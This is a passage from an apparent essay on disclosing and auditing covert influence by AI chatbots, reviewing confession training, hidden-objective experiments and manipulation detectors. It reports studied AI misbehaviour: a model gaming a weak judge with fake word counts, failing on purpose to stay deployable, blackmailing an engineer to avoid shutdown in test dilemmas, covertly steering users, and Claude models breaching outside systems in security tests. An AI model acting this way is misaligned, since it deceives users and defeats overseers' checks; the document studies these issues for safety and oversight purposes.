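Somebody who has the records has to make the disclosure. The copy of Claude that wrote the tip could not have done so in October, because a language model normally keeps nothing from a conversation once it ends, unless somebody saves the text and supplies it again. If a user returns after a month and asks whether the chatbot misled her, the model may answer confidently without any record to go on. Some products store notes between chats, but notes about a user's tastes cannot replace the transcript and the hidden instruction.

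The model is well placed to disclose its influence during the conversation, because it has its instructions and the whole exchange in context and can correct a misleading answer in the next sentence. But its instructions may forbid disclosure, as they did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. In their 1,500 conversations, the chatbot declined the persuader's role in five and revealed its assigned strategy in one, apparently by mistake. The researchers instead put the notice on the survey page, outside the chatbot's control. Companies could similarly put the disclosure in the interface, so that it doesn't depend on the model.

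After the conversation, the main duty to disclose should fall on the operator, the company that runs the product, because it wrote any hidden instruction and usually has the logs and the customers' addresses. In Zurich's case the researchers were the operator, and they should not have left it to the moderators to inform everyone. An operator can also owe disclosure to people who received the output but never signed up to use an AI system, such as the Reddit users and the Philadelphia police.

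The developer, which trained the model, is better placed to notice a slant that comes from training. An operator may see only its own customers' conversations and miss the pattern, while the developer can look across many more. After Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests, for example, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The company also notified everyone affected. However, an earlier and narrower search of 141,000 transcripts had missed an incident from January, which came to light only in August.

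That search covered Anthropic's own tests and training. A developer whose model runs inside another company's shopping app may be unable to see the conversations or contact the shoppers. It should then tell the operator which versions of the model were affected, between which dates and on which subjects, and the operator should tell the shoppers. Anyone who learns of the influence but can't reach the people affected has to inform someone who can. A company that is both developer and operator, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, has to tell them itself.

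Operators have a reason to stay silent or to describe their aims favorably. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a notice of intent is reliable only if the company reports its intent honestly, and they conclude that such notices should be legally binding and open to audit. A developer that discovers an operator hiding its aims could also make disclosure a condition of using the model.

### Before the next decision

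The operator should tell people before their next decision that depends on the influence, because a false belief does most of its damage when somebody acts on it. A correction can prevent that damage if it arrives in time, but even a day late it may only explain what went wrong. A fixed deadline of, say, 30 days would be far too slow for someone about to resign on Monday, and needlessly strict for a user who asked about a novel she won't buy until Christmas.

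For a hidden instruction, this usually means disclosing before or during the conversation, because people may make their first decision before it ends. The book buyers chose their novels while still talking to the chatbot. A shop should also repeat the disclosure at the checkout, because one early notice may not be enough. About a fifth of the people who saw the notice of intent could not correctly recall it at the end of the same survey.

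If nobody knew about the influence when it happened, the operator has to start from the day it finds out. It often can't tell when a user will next decide something, but it can make sensible guesses from the dates of elections, pension contributions and subscription renewals. People who still use the assistant also have to decide how far to trust it when they next open it, so the notice should appear there. If the earlier advice concerned their health, job or savings, the operator should write to them without waiting for them to come back.

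A vague early warning corrects beliefs poorly, as the students who still remembered a red jacket showed, but a precise one takes time to prepare. The operator can therefore send two messages. The first only needs to make the saver wait, so it might say just that the assistant's advice on funds was slanted and that she should hold off on any transfer until she hears more. A week later, she could receive the hidden instruction, the claims it produced and a fair comparison of the funds.

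The rule sets a deadline for disclosure, and an operator that misses it must still disclose. The operator cannot use the rule as an excuse by arguing that there is nothing left to disclose once the decision has passed. A voter who learns after polling day that her assistant had been arguing for one side can still complain, switch to another assistant, and reconsider the issue before the next election.

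## Training a model to report its influence

An operator that wrote a hidden instruction can disclose it, but each user also needs to know how the chatbot acted on it in her own conversation. Staff could not read every transcript, but a model could use the instruction and the transcript to write a report for each user. It would be difficult to get the model to report honestly. Researchers have trained models to admit to failing tasks, giving false answers and having hidden objectives, but apparently not yet to report their influence on real people.

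### A reward for turning oneself in

OpenAI calls its method confession training. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, describe how it works:

1. The model answers a request, and a grader scores the answer in the usual way.
2. A system message asks for a confession, a second output about how the first one fell short. The model lists the requirements that a good answer should have met and reports whether its answer met each one. It also lists uncertainties and judgement calls.
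3. A judge, itself an AI model, scores the confession for honesty and nothing else.
4. The model keeps whatever reward its first answer earned, even if it confesses to cheating.

Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line, except that the culprit is rewarded for turning himself in and keeps what he stole.

Simple arithmetic explains the fourth step. Suppose a model has to write a program that a grader checks by running some tests. If the model has a 10% chance of passing honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, training will favour cheating. The model then has to report whether it cheated. Let *p* be the probability that the judge believes a false denial, and *q* the probability that it verifies an honest admission. If a report that the judge accepts earns one point, denying earns *p* on average and admitting earns *q*, so admitting earns more whenever *q* is greater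 than *p*.

Now suppose admitting the cheating cancelled the point the model had won by it. Denying would then earn 1 + *p*, and admitting would earn only *q*. Since *q* can't exceed 1, admitting would never earn more than denying, however good the judge was.

Barak and colleagues expect *q* to be high because a model that cheated on purpose can show how it did so. The judge then has to check only the fault the model points out, which is easier than searching the whole answer. This is plausible for a rigged test but less certain for influence on a user. A judge that sees only the conversation may accept "I gave balanced advice" and have no way to verify "I favoured this fund because the operator told me to". If the judge accepted the denial 80% of the time and the admission 60%, training would teach the model to deny. The judge therefore needs the hidden instruction as well as the transcript.

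### Counting to twelve

OpenAI tested the argument with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, and the same judge scored both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge by writing the required number after each sentence, whatever its real length. In a letter from a chef trying a new sport, for example, it labelled the opening sentence "(12)". In its confession, the model acknowledged that the sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

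As training went on, the judge got worse at spotting answers that broke the rule, but the confessions became more accurate, reaching nearly 100%. This is good evidence that admitting a fault can be easier than hiding it, even when the judge is easy to fool. But most faults are harder to check than a wrong word count, and one-sided advice is much harder.

### What confessions leave out

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training, using tests unlike the training tasks. When the model had misbehaved, training made it considerably more likely to report the behaviour and state that it broke a specific requirement. Before training, its confessions had more often expressed uncertainty. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, because even the untrained model rarely reported misbehaviour in those cases.

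On one test the confessions seemed to get worse. The model had read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to fail on purpose. In most of the confessions that counted as failures, it admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it did so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline. In a disclosure to a user, though, leaving out the motive would be serious, because the woman with savings to invest can see from the transcript that the chatbot praised one fund but not why it did so.

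They also name some limits of the method. Models confess less reliably when they went wrong through confusion than when they did so on purpose. A confession has a fixed format, so a model may answer every question honestly and still leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about. A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, can reveal such problems.

OpenAI compared confessions with chains of thought by giving one or both to a monitor, an AI system that looks for particular features of a model's behaviour. Some of the tests concerned whether a hint or bias had influenced the model's answer. In many cases the monitor did worse with confessions than with chains of thought, though confessions sometimes helped. The tests on hints and bias are more relevant to influence than the others, but they cover what influenced the model, whereas a disclosure has to explain how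 the model influenced somebody else.

Written reasoning may become less useful. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes confessions more valuable, since Barak and colleagues found that they work even for models that write no reasoning. But it also leaves a judge with less evidence to check them against.

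### Admitting a hidden objective

The experiments that most resemble covert influence are in *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025). They gave a model an ordinary task along with a second objective that it was told to keep secret. Two of these objectives were ones a company could easily want a chatbot to pursue. In one task, the model had to arrange travel for conference visitors while booking only American Airlines, although its flights cost far more. In another, it worked as a tutor and tried to get the user to reveal their email address.

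Li and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on conversations unrelated to hidden objectives. The training used two short conversations about each of 385 school-level questions. The model gave the right answer in one and a wrong answer in the other. In both, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly.

Before this training, GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective when the researchers asked directly. Afterwards it nearly always did, and it falsely reported one in at most 1% of the runs where it had none. Further questions drew out 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none before. In three of the four tasks, this worked equally well when the researchers gave the model an innocent cover story.

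Asking about hidden objectives worked best. Asking about harm worked worst, partly because overpriced flights are not obviously harmful. Li and colleagues suspect that models also learn in training to avoid calling themselves harmful. An operator should therefore ask its model what it was trying to get the user to do, and have someone else judge whether that was harmful.

The trained model also reported its instructions more reliably than its actions. It achieved the hidden objective in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task, but it reported having the objective whether or not it had achieved it. A user needs to know both what the model was instructed to do and whether it did it. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, many people never heard the argument their chatbot had been secretly instructed to make, so a report based on the instruction alone would have misinformed them.

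The researchers had ordered the model to keep the secret, so it may have confessed partly because training made it less obedient. When system instructions conflicted with the user's, GPT-4.1 followed the system instructions 61% of the time after training, down from 72% before. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause. Operators have good reason to care, because a model that ignores an order to hide a sponsor might also ignore an order to protect another customer's data.

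One way to avoid this side effect is to train a separate reporter. Li and colleagues tested their trained model on conversations that the original GPT-4.1 had conducted. It detected hidden objectives almost as well as before, but it recovered fewer details and resisted the cover stories less well. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a related design, in which the honest reporter is a small set of added weights that stay switched off while the model works normally, so training them can't change how the chatbot behaves.

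In all of Li and colleagues' tasks, the model's instructions contained the hidden objective. They warn that a model may learn an objective in training without being able to describe it. Marks, Nanda and their co-authors (2026) studied a slant learned in training in Qwen3, a family of Chinese models. The models often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, so they have the information. Honesty training helped, but no technique removed all the falsehoods.

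### Honest or just thorough

Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) also trained models to report their own deceptions. This raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52% across five settings that differed from the training data. Three of the settings used models that the researchers had trained to lie.

They also tried to get the model to always be honest inside a specially marked block of text, much as OpenAI does with confessions. They trained the model to write in a distinctive style inside the block, and in one version they also trained it to lie outside the block in answer to the same questions. The model still told the same lies inside the block as outside it, and none of this worked better than training the model to be more honest everywhere and asking for the block at the end.

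Samuel Marks, whose group did this work, concludes that training a model to correct its lies carries over to new situations, but only if the training includes situations where the model would otherwise have lied. Li and colleagues' results support him. When they wrote the wrong answers into the conversation themselves and trained GPT-4.1 only to admit them, most of the benefit disappeared. GPT-4.1 already admitted such errors before training, so the training had no dishonesty to correct.

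Marks is more sceptical, and suspects that training made the confessions of OpenAI's model more thorough without making the model more honest. The model confessed fairly well before confession training, and the researchers found no deliberate omissions in its faulty confessions either before or after. Barak and Wu accept that Marks may be right, but they point to the word-count experiment, in which confessions improved while the model was learning to fool the grader. Marks doubts that the confessions would have become less honest without the confession reward, so repeating the experiment without it would help to settle the matter.

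The woman with savings to invest might not care whether a report improved because the model became more honest or more careful. But a chatbot told to hide its aim is under pressure to conceal it, and thoroughness alone won't overcome that pressure. The results from Li and colleagues are therefore more relevant to hidden instructions than OpenAI's, even though their training was much simpler.

### How far the training carries over

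A developer can't train a model on every way of influencing people, so what the model learns from some cases has to carry over to others. The evidence on whether lessons from alignment training carry over in this way is mixed.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well reduced it to about 3%, and using a larger set of these responses reduced it to about 1%.

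But this training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes the warning sign but leaves most of the problem.

The researchers got better results by training on conversations in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. This matched the best result on the original test with about one twenty-eighth as much training text, and the model also did better in a broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution. Training a model on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AI systems also helped, cutting the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

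This suggests that a model trained only to admit to sponsored books may admit to little else. Testing it on more sponsored books would then make the training look successful. A better test would use kinds of influence absent from the training, such as flattery or paltering. The developer could also borrow the advice method. For instance, a user who recommended a builder to a friend without mentioning the commission might ask what to tell the friend, and the model would explain why the friend should know and what to say. Nobody seems to have tried this for disclosure.

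Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Research that Anthropic published in August 2026 similarly found that models trained to detect lies barely did better on unfamiliar kinds of lies than models given only a prompt. By contrast, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that training OpenAI's models on realistic scenarios improved their results across dozens of tests, including in subjects outside the training. These results don't directly conflict, because the two laboratories trained for different things and measured them differently. But a developer can't assume that training a model to be honest about failed tasks will also make it honest about its influence.

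### What to tell the user

A confession in OpenAI's format would make a poor notice for users because it covers every requirement of a task, including the ones the model met. A user needs to know only what should change her view of the advice. The disclosure should have four parts. The table shows what the model might write for each part to the woman who asked about funds, and what a judge could use to check it during training.

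| Part | Example | What the judge needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | "The company instructed me to steer you toward its own fund." | The hidden instruction |
| Method | "I asked about the preferences this fund suits, then used your answers to argue for it." | The transcript |
| False or selective claims | "I said the fund's fees were low. Two similar funds that I didn't mention charge less." | The transcript and accurate data on other funds |
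| Decisions to revisit | "You said you would transfer your savings on Friday. Please compare the other funds first." | The transcript |

The aim comes first because it is what the user is least able to work out herself. If the slant came from training rather than an instruction, the model should describe the pattern without inventing a motive. She learns from the method which of her own reasons the chatbot drew out.

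The third part has to name each claim, including true ones the model selected to mislead, since a model can conceal a great deal without making a false claim, as Anthropic's researchers point out. Selection is harder for the judge to check, because it can't detect that the cheaper funds are missing unless it has information about them.

The last part should name a particular decision if the conversation contains one, because general advice to reconsider everything would be tiring to follow and easy to ignore. If the user hasn't mentioned a decision, the model can list the choices its advice was likely to affect.

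The existing experiments don't show that a model can write all this accurately. A confession covers whether an answer met its requirements, so a chatbot that pushed the fund as its operator instructed could truthfully report full compliance. Developers would therefore have to make honesty toward the user a requirement, even when the operator's instructions conflict with it. They would also have to test the reports on people, because an accurate report may still be hard to understand or fail to correct what the user believes.

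### Designing the reward

User ratings would be a bad way to train disclosures because, as *Avoiding AI Deception* explains, they can reward untrue answers that people prefer. They could also penalize a true admission that people dislike. The flags in the DISARM experiment sharply lowered people's trust in the chatbot, so a developer who trained on such reactions would teach the model not to disclose its influence.

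The developer should exclude every rating a user gives after a disclosure, not just her ratings of the disclosure itself, because her annoyance may lower her rating of the whole conversation. The developer also should not choose between versions of a model mainly by how much users like them, since the more forthcoming version could easily lose. A judge, rather than the user, should score the disclosure for accuracy.

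Since an honest report does not reduce the model's reward, the model could also influence people first and confess later. Confession training is not designed to prevent this. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions report misbehaviour after the fact, and the models that Li and colleagues trained pursued their hidden objectives as successfully as before. The developer therefore needs to penalise covert influence in the first answer separately, using evidence other than the confession. If the confession were used as evidence, the model would again lose its reward for the first answer by admitting influence, and training would favour denial.

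This rule is uncomfortable to follow because the confession may be the best evidence the developer has. The developer can still use confessions to warn users and decide what to look for in other conversations.

A model may also confess too much. OpenAI's researchers noticed that their judge tended to prefer longer confessions, and on some tests false admissions rose slightly after training. Even a low error rate could produce many false notices. If covert influence occurred in 100 of 10,000 conversations, a model that reported 98% of those cases and made false admissions in 1% of the others would send 98 correct notices and 99 false ones. The false notices would frighten users for no reason, and users would learn to ignore the correct ones.

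The reward should therefore give full credit for correctly reporting that there is nothing to disclose, and subtract points for admissions that the instruction and transcript don't support. Half of the conversations Li and colleagues used for training contained no error to admit, which is a sensible precedent. Without this credit, a model could earn more reward by misleading a user and then admitting it, because an admission is easier to verify than a claim to have done nothing wrong.

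Another of their experiments shows the danger of forcing admissions. They took very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same answer, which suggests that it believed the answer. Training it to call that answer false largely destroyed the benefit for its honesty about hidden objectives, while training it to call the answer true restored much of it. So if a judge insists that a model manipulated somebody when nothing the model has learned supports this, the training may teach it to say whatever the judge wants. The model should be able to report that it doesn't know why it favoured one side.

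*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers a way to check, before training, whether a reward will teach a model to make claims it can't support, and a training schedule that avoids this. These could help reduce both false denials and false admissions. However, the experiments used small models on a synthetic task, a coding task and school mathematics, and nobody has tested the method on open-ended tasks such as financial advice.

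Finally, a model sees only what a user types, so it can't observe what she came to believe. She may agree out of politeness and do nothing, or leave without replying and move her savings the next morning. The judge can't see her beliefs either, so rewarding a model for reporting them would reward guesses. The model can ask whether she has already ordered a transfer, since the answer affects what she should do next, but only she can say whether she would still choose the fund.

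## Checking whether the reports are true and complete

A model trained to report its influence can still get the report wrong, so somebody else has to check it. There are four things to find out:

1. Did the chatbot covertly influence the person, or try to?
2. Did the model report it?
3. Was the report accurate and complete?
4. Did reading it help the person?

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) questioned a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the scoring of AI answers. It admitted to having a hidden objective, which a test that only counted admissions would have recorded as a success. But it denied that anyone had trained it to exploit such flaws, and it said yes when asked if it secretly wanted to take over the world.

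### Why the conversation alone is not enough

Users can't easily tell whether a chatbot steered them. Most of the book buyers that Salvi and colleagues studied didn't notice the promotion. A user who does suspect something can't confirm it, because an honest chatbot that recommends a fund on its merits and a chatbot instructed to promote it may write much the same thing.

Outside readers do little better. When Smith and colleagues were building DISARM, the interface that flags manipulative replies, two of them independently labelled 100 of the chatbot's replies. They measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement people would reach by chance:

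*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance predicts. Suppose each person flags half of the 100 replies. They would agree on about 50 by chance, so if they agree on 70, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.4.

The two researchers' agreement scores ranged from 0.352 to 0.486. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) uses a scale on which 0.41 to 0.60 counts as moderate agreement, so the lower figure is below moderate. A language model that labeled the replies from the text barely agreed with the researchers, with a kappa of 0.010 to 0.106.

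Carelessness probably wasn't the reason. Three members of the same team later sorted users' responses to the chatbot into types, and scored 0.82 on a similar measure. But they had first refined their definitions together on 30 conversations, so more practice might have improved the manipulation labels too.

Other teams have had similar trouble. For *SELF-PERCEPT*, five students judged whether dialogues contained mental manipulation, and agreed with a kappa of 0.429. They agreed more easily on harmless dialogues and struggled with denial and feigned innocence. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), the study from which Smith and colleagues adapted their chatbot, two trained raters scored 17 conversations for manipulation from 1 to 5 and gave the same score in only 35% of them. Yet the average rating for pursuing a hidden incentive was 4.54 for the manipulative chatbots and 1.42 for the harmless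 ones. Ratings like these can therefore show that a product is manipulative, but they are a poor basis for telling a particular user that it manipulated her.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested an AI judge that looked for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. The judge matched experts' labels 95% of the time on clear examples, but matched ordinary people's labels only 57% of the time on borderline ones. Experts also labelled a few of the borderline replies. Their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on a kappa-like scale, and their agreement with the ordinary raters was slightly below zero. DeepMind takes this as a sign that the judge detected something the ordinary raters missed. But 0.15 is very low, and a simpler explanation is that nobody knows exactly where the boundary between manipulative and acceptable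 replies lies.

Finding a manipulative technique also doesn't establish that it worked. In DeepMind's conversations about public policy, 30.3% of replies contained at least one technique when the chatbot was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was only told to argue for a side. The two versions didn't differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs, and conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less belief change.

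After labelling from the text failed, Smith and colleagues had DISARM rely on the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which could contain at most one tactic and one hidden incentive. None of the 12 people who tried an early version rejected a label outright, but this is weak support because people who have just read that a chatbot may be manipulative will find most such labels plausible. A plan is good evidence of what the chatbot was aiming at, but the reply may not follow the plan and may mislead in ways the plan didn't include. Outside the laboratory, checkers may not have a plan to look at.

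### Starting from the answer

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by giving the model a hidden aim themselves, so that they know the answer before they ask. Three measures then describe how well the model reports:

- **Recall** is the share of real cases that it reports.
- **Precision** is the share of its reports that are right.
- **Specificity** is the share of clean conversations in which it correctly reports nothing.

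In the closest published audit, Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual errors, then asked it about hidden objectives. They ran each of four tasks 20 times with a hidden objective and 20 times without one, and checked the model's answers against its instructions. The trained model scored 0.98 out of 1 on a combined measure of recall and precision. To measure accuracy, they split each objective into three details, repeated their questions ten times, and counted a detail only if it came up in at least half of the repetitions, which is a sensible guard against details that a model makes up once.

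However, their answer key covered only the model's instructions, not its actions, and they had only 80 conversations without a hidden objective. That is too few to measure a rare error, because the true false-alarm rate could be 3 or 4% even if none of the 80 produced a false alarm. An audit needs about 300 such conversations with no false alarms to rule out a rate above 1%.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute show why it matters to include clean cases, meaning models without the hidden behaviour being tested for. They asked models about four hidden behaviours that the models did not have, such as inventing citations or subtly promoting themselves. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model from Meta, falsely confessed to each behaviour on 7 or 8 of 40 questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most one question. If an audit had included only models with the behaviours, Llama's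 tendency to confess would have looked like honesty.

They also found that tests on instructed lies can overstate a method's accuracy. Three tools that try to detect lies from a model's internal activity or word probabilities had a median accuracy of 81 to 85% when a system message had told the model to lie. Guessing would score 50%. When the researchers had instead trained the model to deceive, the tools' accuracy fell to between 50 and 65%. An AI judge that read the model's written reasoning still reached 82%, partly because the researchers had picked cases in which the reasoning revealed the lie.

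### A proposed audit

No published audit seems to answer all four questions, but researchers could build one largely from existing parts. One proposal, using the example of savings, would run as follows:

1. Recruit adults who agree in advance that a chatbot may try to steer them without saying so, and get an ethics board's approval.
2. Ask each person to divide an imaginary $1,000 between two invented funds, talk to the chatbot, and divide it again.
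3. Secretly instruct some of the chatbots, chosen at random, to favour one fund. Give others no aim. Give a third group a confidential instruction that steers nobody, such as not to mention a future feature of the app.
4. Have two people who know the instruction read each transcript and record whether the chatbot acted on it.
5. Ask every model for a disclosure in the same words, and score it against the instruction and the transcript.
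6. Let a random half of the participants read the disclosure and then divide the money a third time. The others do this before they read it.
7. Tell everybody the truth, and correct any disclosure that was wrong.

The invented funds come from DeepMind's study, which gave each one a fixed list of points for and against. Using them avoids putting people's real savings at risk and lets the auditors check the chatbot's advice against the list for omissions. If a chatbot never mentions that the risky fund holds many unprofitable companies, the auditors know that the disclosure should report the omission. With real funds, they would have to argue about which facts a fair adviser would have included.

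The third group tests whether the model can distinguish keeping a secret from steering someone. Many honest chatbots have confidential instructions, and if a model reported all of them as manipulation, its reports would be useless.

The readers in step 4 know what to look for, so their task is easier than that of the people who labelled DISARM's replies. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) measured how much knowing this helps AI judges. GPT-4.1 missed 20% of manipulative answers and wrongly flagged 19% of harmless ones when it wasn't told which kind of manipulation to look for. When it was given a description of that kind, it missed 12% and wrongly flagged 10%.

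Some false statements will have nothing to do with the hidden aim. In one test in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie only if the model had instructions to deceive and gets the same item right without them. The auditors could ask an uninstructed copy of the chatbot about the funds' fees. If that copy also gets the fees wrong, the mistake needs correcting but doesn't belong in a confession of bias.

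Step 6 gives the residual effect, measured against people whose chatbot had no aim. Because everyone reads whatever report the model wrote, the audit also measures how a false report affects someone whose chatbot was honest. Participants will be warier than ordinary users because they know that steering is possible, so the audit may understate how much a chatbot can influence people. This possible understatement matters less for scoring the reports.

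The auditors should repeat the test with models that acquired a slant in training, given the drop Cooney and colleagues found. They should also keep the specific aims secret from the developer until the audit is over, so that the model can't have been trained on them.

### Why most reports could be wrong

A model can do well in this audit and still send mostly false reports. Suppose 300 of 10,000 conversations contain covert influence, and the model reports 80% of those but also wrongly reports influence in 5% of the rest. It would then send 240 true reports and 485 false ones.

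| | Covert influence | No covert influence | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model reports influence | 240 | 485 | 725 |
| Model reports nothing | 60 | 9,215 | 9,275 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Only 240 of the 725 reports, about a third, are correct. False alarms outnumber real cases because clean conversations are so much more common. Overall accuracy hides this problem. The model classifies 94.6% of the conversations correctly, but a model that never reported anything would get 97% right.

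Srivastav and colleagues give the general formula:

*precision = (recall × share of real cases) ÷ (recall × share of real cases + false-alarm rate × share of clean cases)*

In their own results, GPT-4.1 caught 99% of the answers that steered people away from legitimate subjects by refusing or moralising. When half of the answers were of this kind, 82% of its alarms were right. If only 5% were, that share would fall to about 19%, according to the formula.

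Better judges may help, but a newer model isn't necessarily a better judge. When neither model was told what to look for, GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 (10% vs. 19%) but missed more real cases (27% vs. 20%). The tests were also easy, since they used single answers in which the manipulation was meant to be obvious.

The formula suggests that an easy way to make reports more accurate is to ask for them mainly where there is already reason to suspect influence. If an operator's records show that a hidden instruction was active, and the chatbot acted on it in half of the conversations, the same model with the same error rates would be right in 94% of its reports. A search for slants that nobody knows about has no such evidence to start from, so its results shouldn't go straight to users.

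The harm to the 485 people with false reports goes beyond fright. Suppose the woman with savings had talked to an honest chatbot. A notice that it had manipulated her could lead her to drop a fund that suits her. If a corrective argument came with the notice, it would push her away from a fair judgement, because the chatbot had not skewed that judgement.

How sure an operator has to be depends on what it puts in the notice. A one-in-three chance that a user got slanted advice is enough to suggest that she put off a large transfer for a few days, but not enough to tell her that the company deceived her. The operator also shouldn't tell the other 9,275 people that their conversations were unaffected, because that would falsely reassure the 60 of them whom the company had steered.

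### A second look

A second reviewer would have to read only the 725 flagged conversations. At five minutes each, that takes about 60 hours, compared with more than 800 for all 10,000.

Suppose the second reviewer made errors at the rate GPT-4.1 did when it was told what to look for. It would confirm about 211 of the 240 true reports and 49 of the 485 false ones. Four out of five notices would then be right, instead of one in three, but 89 of the 300 affected people would get no notice, up from 60.

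The real gain would probably be smaller. This arithmetic assumes the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes, but a conversation that misled one AI model may well mislead another. A second reviewer is most useful if it has evidence the first lacked, such as the operator's instruction, accurate data about the products, or answers to the same question from a chatbot without the instruction. A person should make the final decision when the notice concerns someone's health, job or savings.

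Rereading the flagged conversations won't reveal the ones the model missed. To find those, reviewers would have to read a random sample of the rest. In this example, a sample of 1,000 would contain only six or seven real cases, and reviewers might not recognise all of them. This is a strong argument for testing recall on planted cases, because auditors can make those as common as they like.

### What a review board would add

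The company could do everything described so far itself, but it would then be checking its own work. In research, a separate body, the institutional review board, oversees how researchers treat participants, and four of its features are worth copying.

The review board is partly independent. A member with a conflicting interest in a study cannot take part in reviewing it, except to answer the board's questions. But in most cases the board belongs to the university, and one or two outside members may not be enough to make up for that.

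An ethics board decides whether to approve a deceptive study before it begins. An outside body could hardly approve every instruction that every company gives a chatbot, but it could approve the disclosure system before launch, based on an audit like the one above. It could also rule on any request to withhold a disclosure, since that is where the company's judgement is least trustworthy.

A research ethics board keeps records, including minutes of its decisions and copies of the proposals it reviewed. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a dated log of every version of its instructions, the disclosures sent, and the company's reasons for withholding any. Without this log, nobody could later establish what instructions the chatbot had at a given time.

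Participants in most studies also get the name of someone to contact about their rights. A user who doubts a disclosure, or suspects that she should have received one, likewise needs someone outside the company to complain to. But complaints can't be the main check, since people rarely complain about influence they didn't notice.

Review boards examine a study much more closely before it starts than afterwards, and researchers almost never measure whether a debriefing worked. For example, the University of Zurich approved the Reddit experiment, but the people deceived in it did not get a proper debriefing. To avoid this weakness, a body that oversees AI disclosures would have to put most of its effort into the period after approval.

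No existing organisation is an obvious fit for all four roles. Commercial auditors could run the tests, but they would want repeat business from the company, so a regulator should choose the auditor and bill the company. Government institutes have the technical skill. Cooney and colleagues, for example, have released their test questions, deceptive models and detectors for others to use. However, a government is a poor judge of political persuasion if the chatbot's hidden aim suits it. Regulators can compel a company to hand over records, but Srivastav and colleagues point out that they need better evidence than current detectors supply, because enforcing a ban on manipulative AI requires someone to recognise manipulation. It seems best to split the work, with auditors testing the models, a regulator holding the power to demand records and impose penalties, and a separate complaints body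 hearing from users.

### Checking without reading everyone's chats

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. An auditor who read 10,000 conversations to find 300 cases of covert influence would intrude on 9,700 people who had nothing to gain from it. Study participants have usually agreed to let researchers see their data, but most chatbot users haven't agreed to let an auditor read their conversations.

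Auditors can do much of the checking without reading users' conversations. The operator's instructions contain no user's secrets, so an auditor bound by confidentiality can read all of them and find out which aims the company was hiding. The planted cases come from volunteers. Together, the instructions and the planted cases can establish what the company told its chatbot to do and how reliably the model reports such instructions.

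Somebody has to see a user's transcript to establish whether her report was right, and the least intrusive way is to let her decide whether to share it. Each disclosure could include a button that sends the report, the transcript and the relevant instruction to the complaints body. Users who are angry or already suspicious will press it most, so the results can't give an error rate for the whole service.

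The company could estimate that rate by asking a random sample of users for permission to review one conversation, with identifying details removed. Some will refuse, and they may be the people with the most sensitive conversations, where covert influence could do the most damage. An AI reviewer running on the company's computers could review those conversations and pass only totals to the auditor. The auditor would first have to test that reviewer on planted cases, because nobody outside the company could look at the conversations behind its totals.

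Privacy also limits how long the evidence lasts. A careful company might delete chats after 30 days, so an auditor who learns of a slant in the autumn can't check how the slant affected chats in the spring. The company can keep the log of instructions for longer without exposing anyone.
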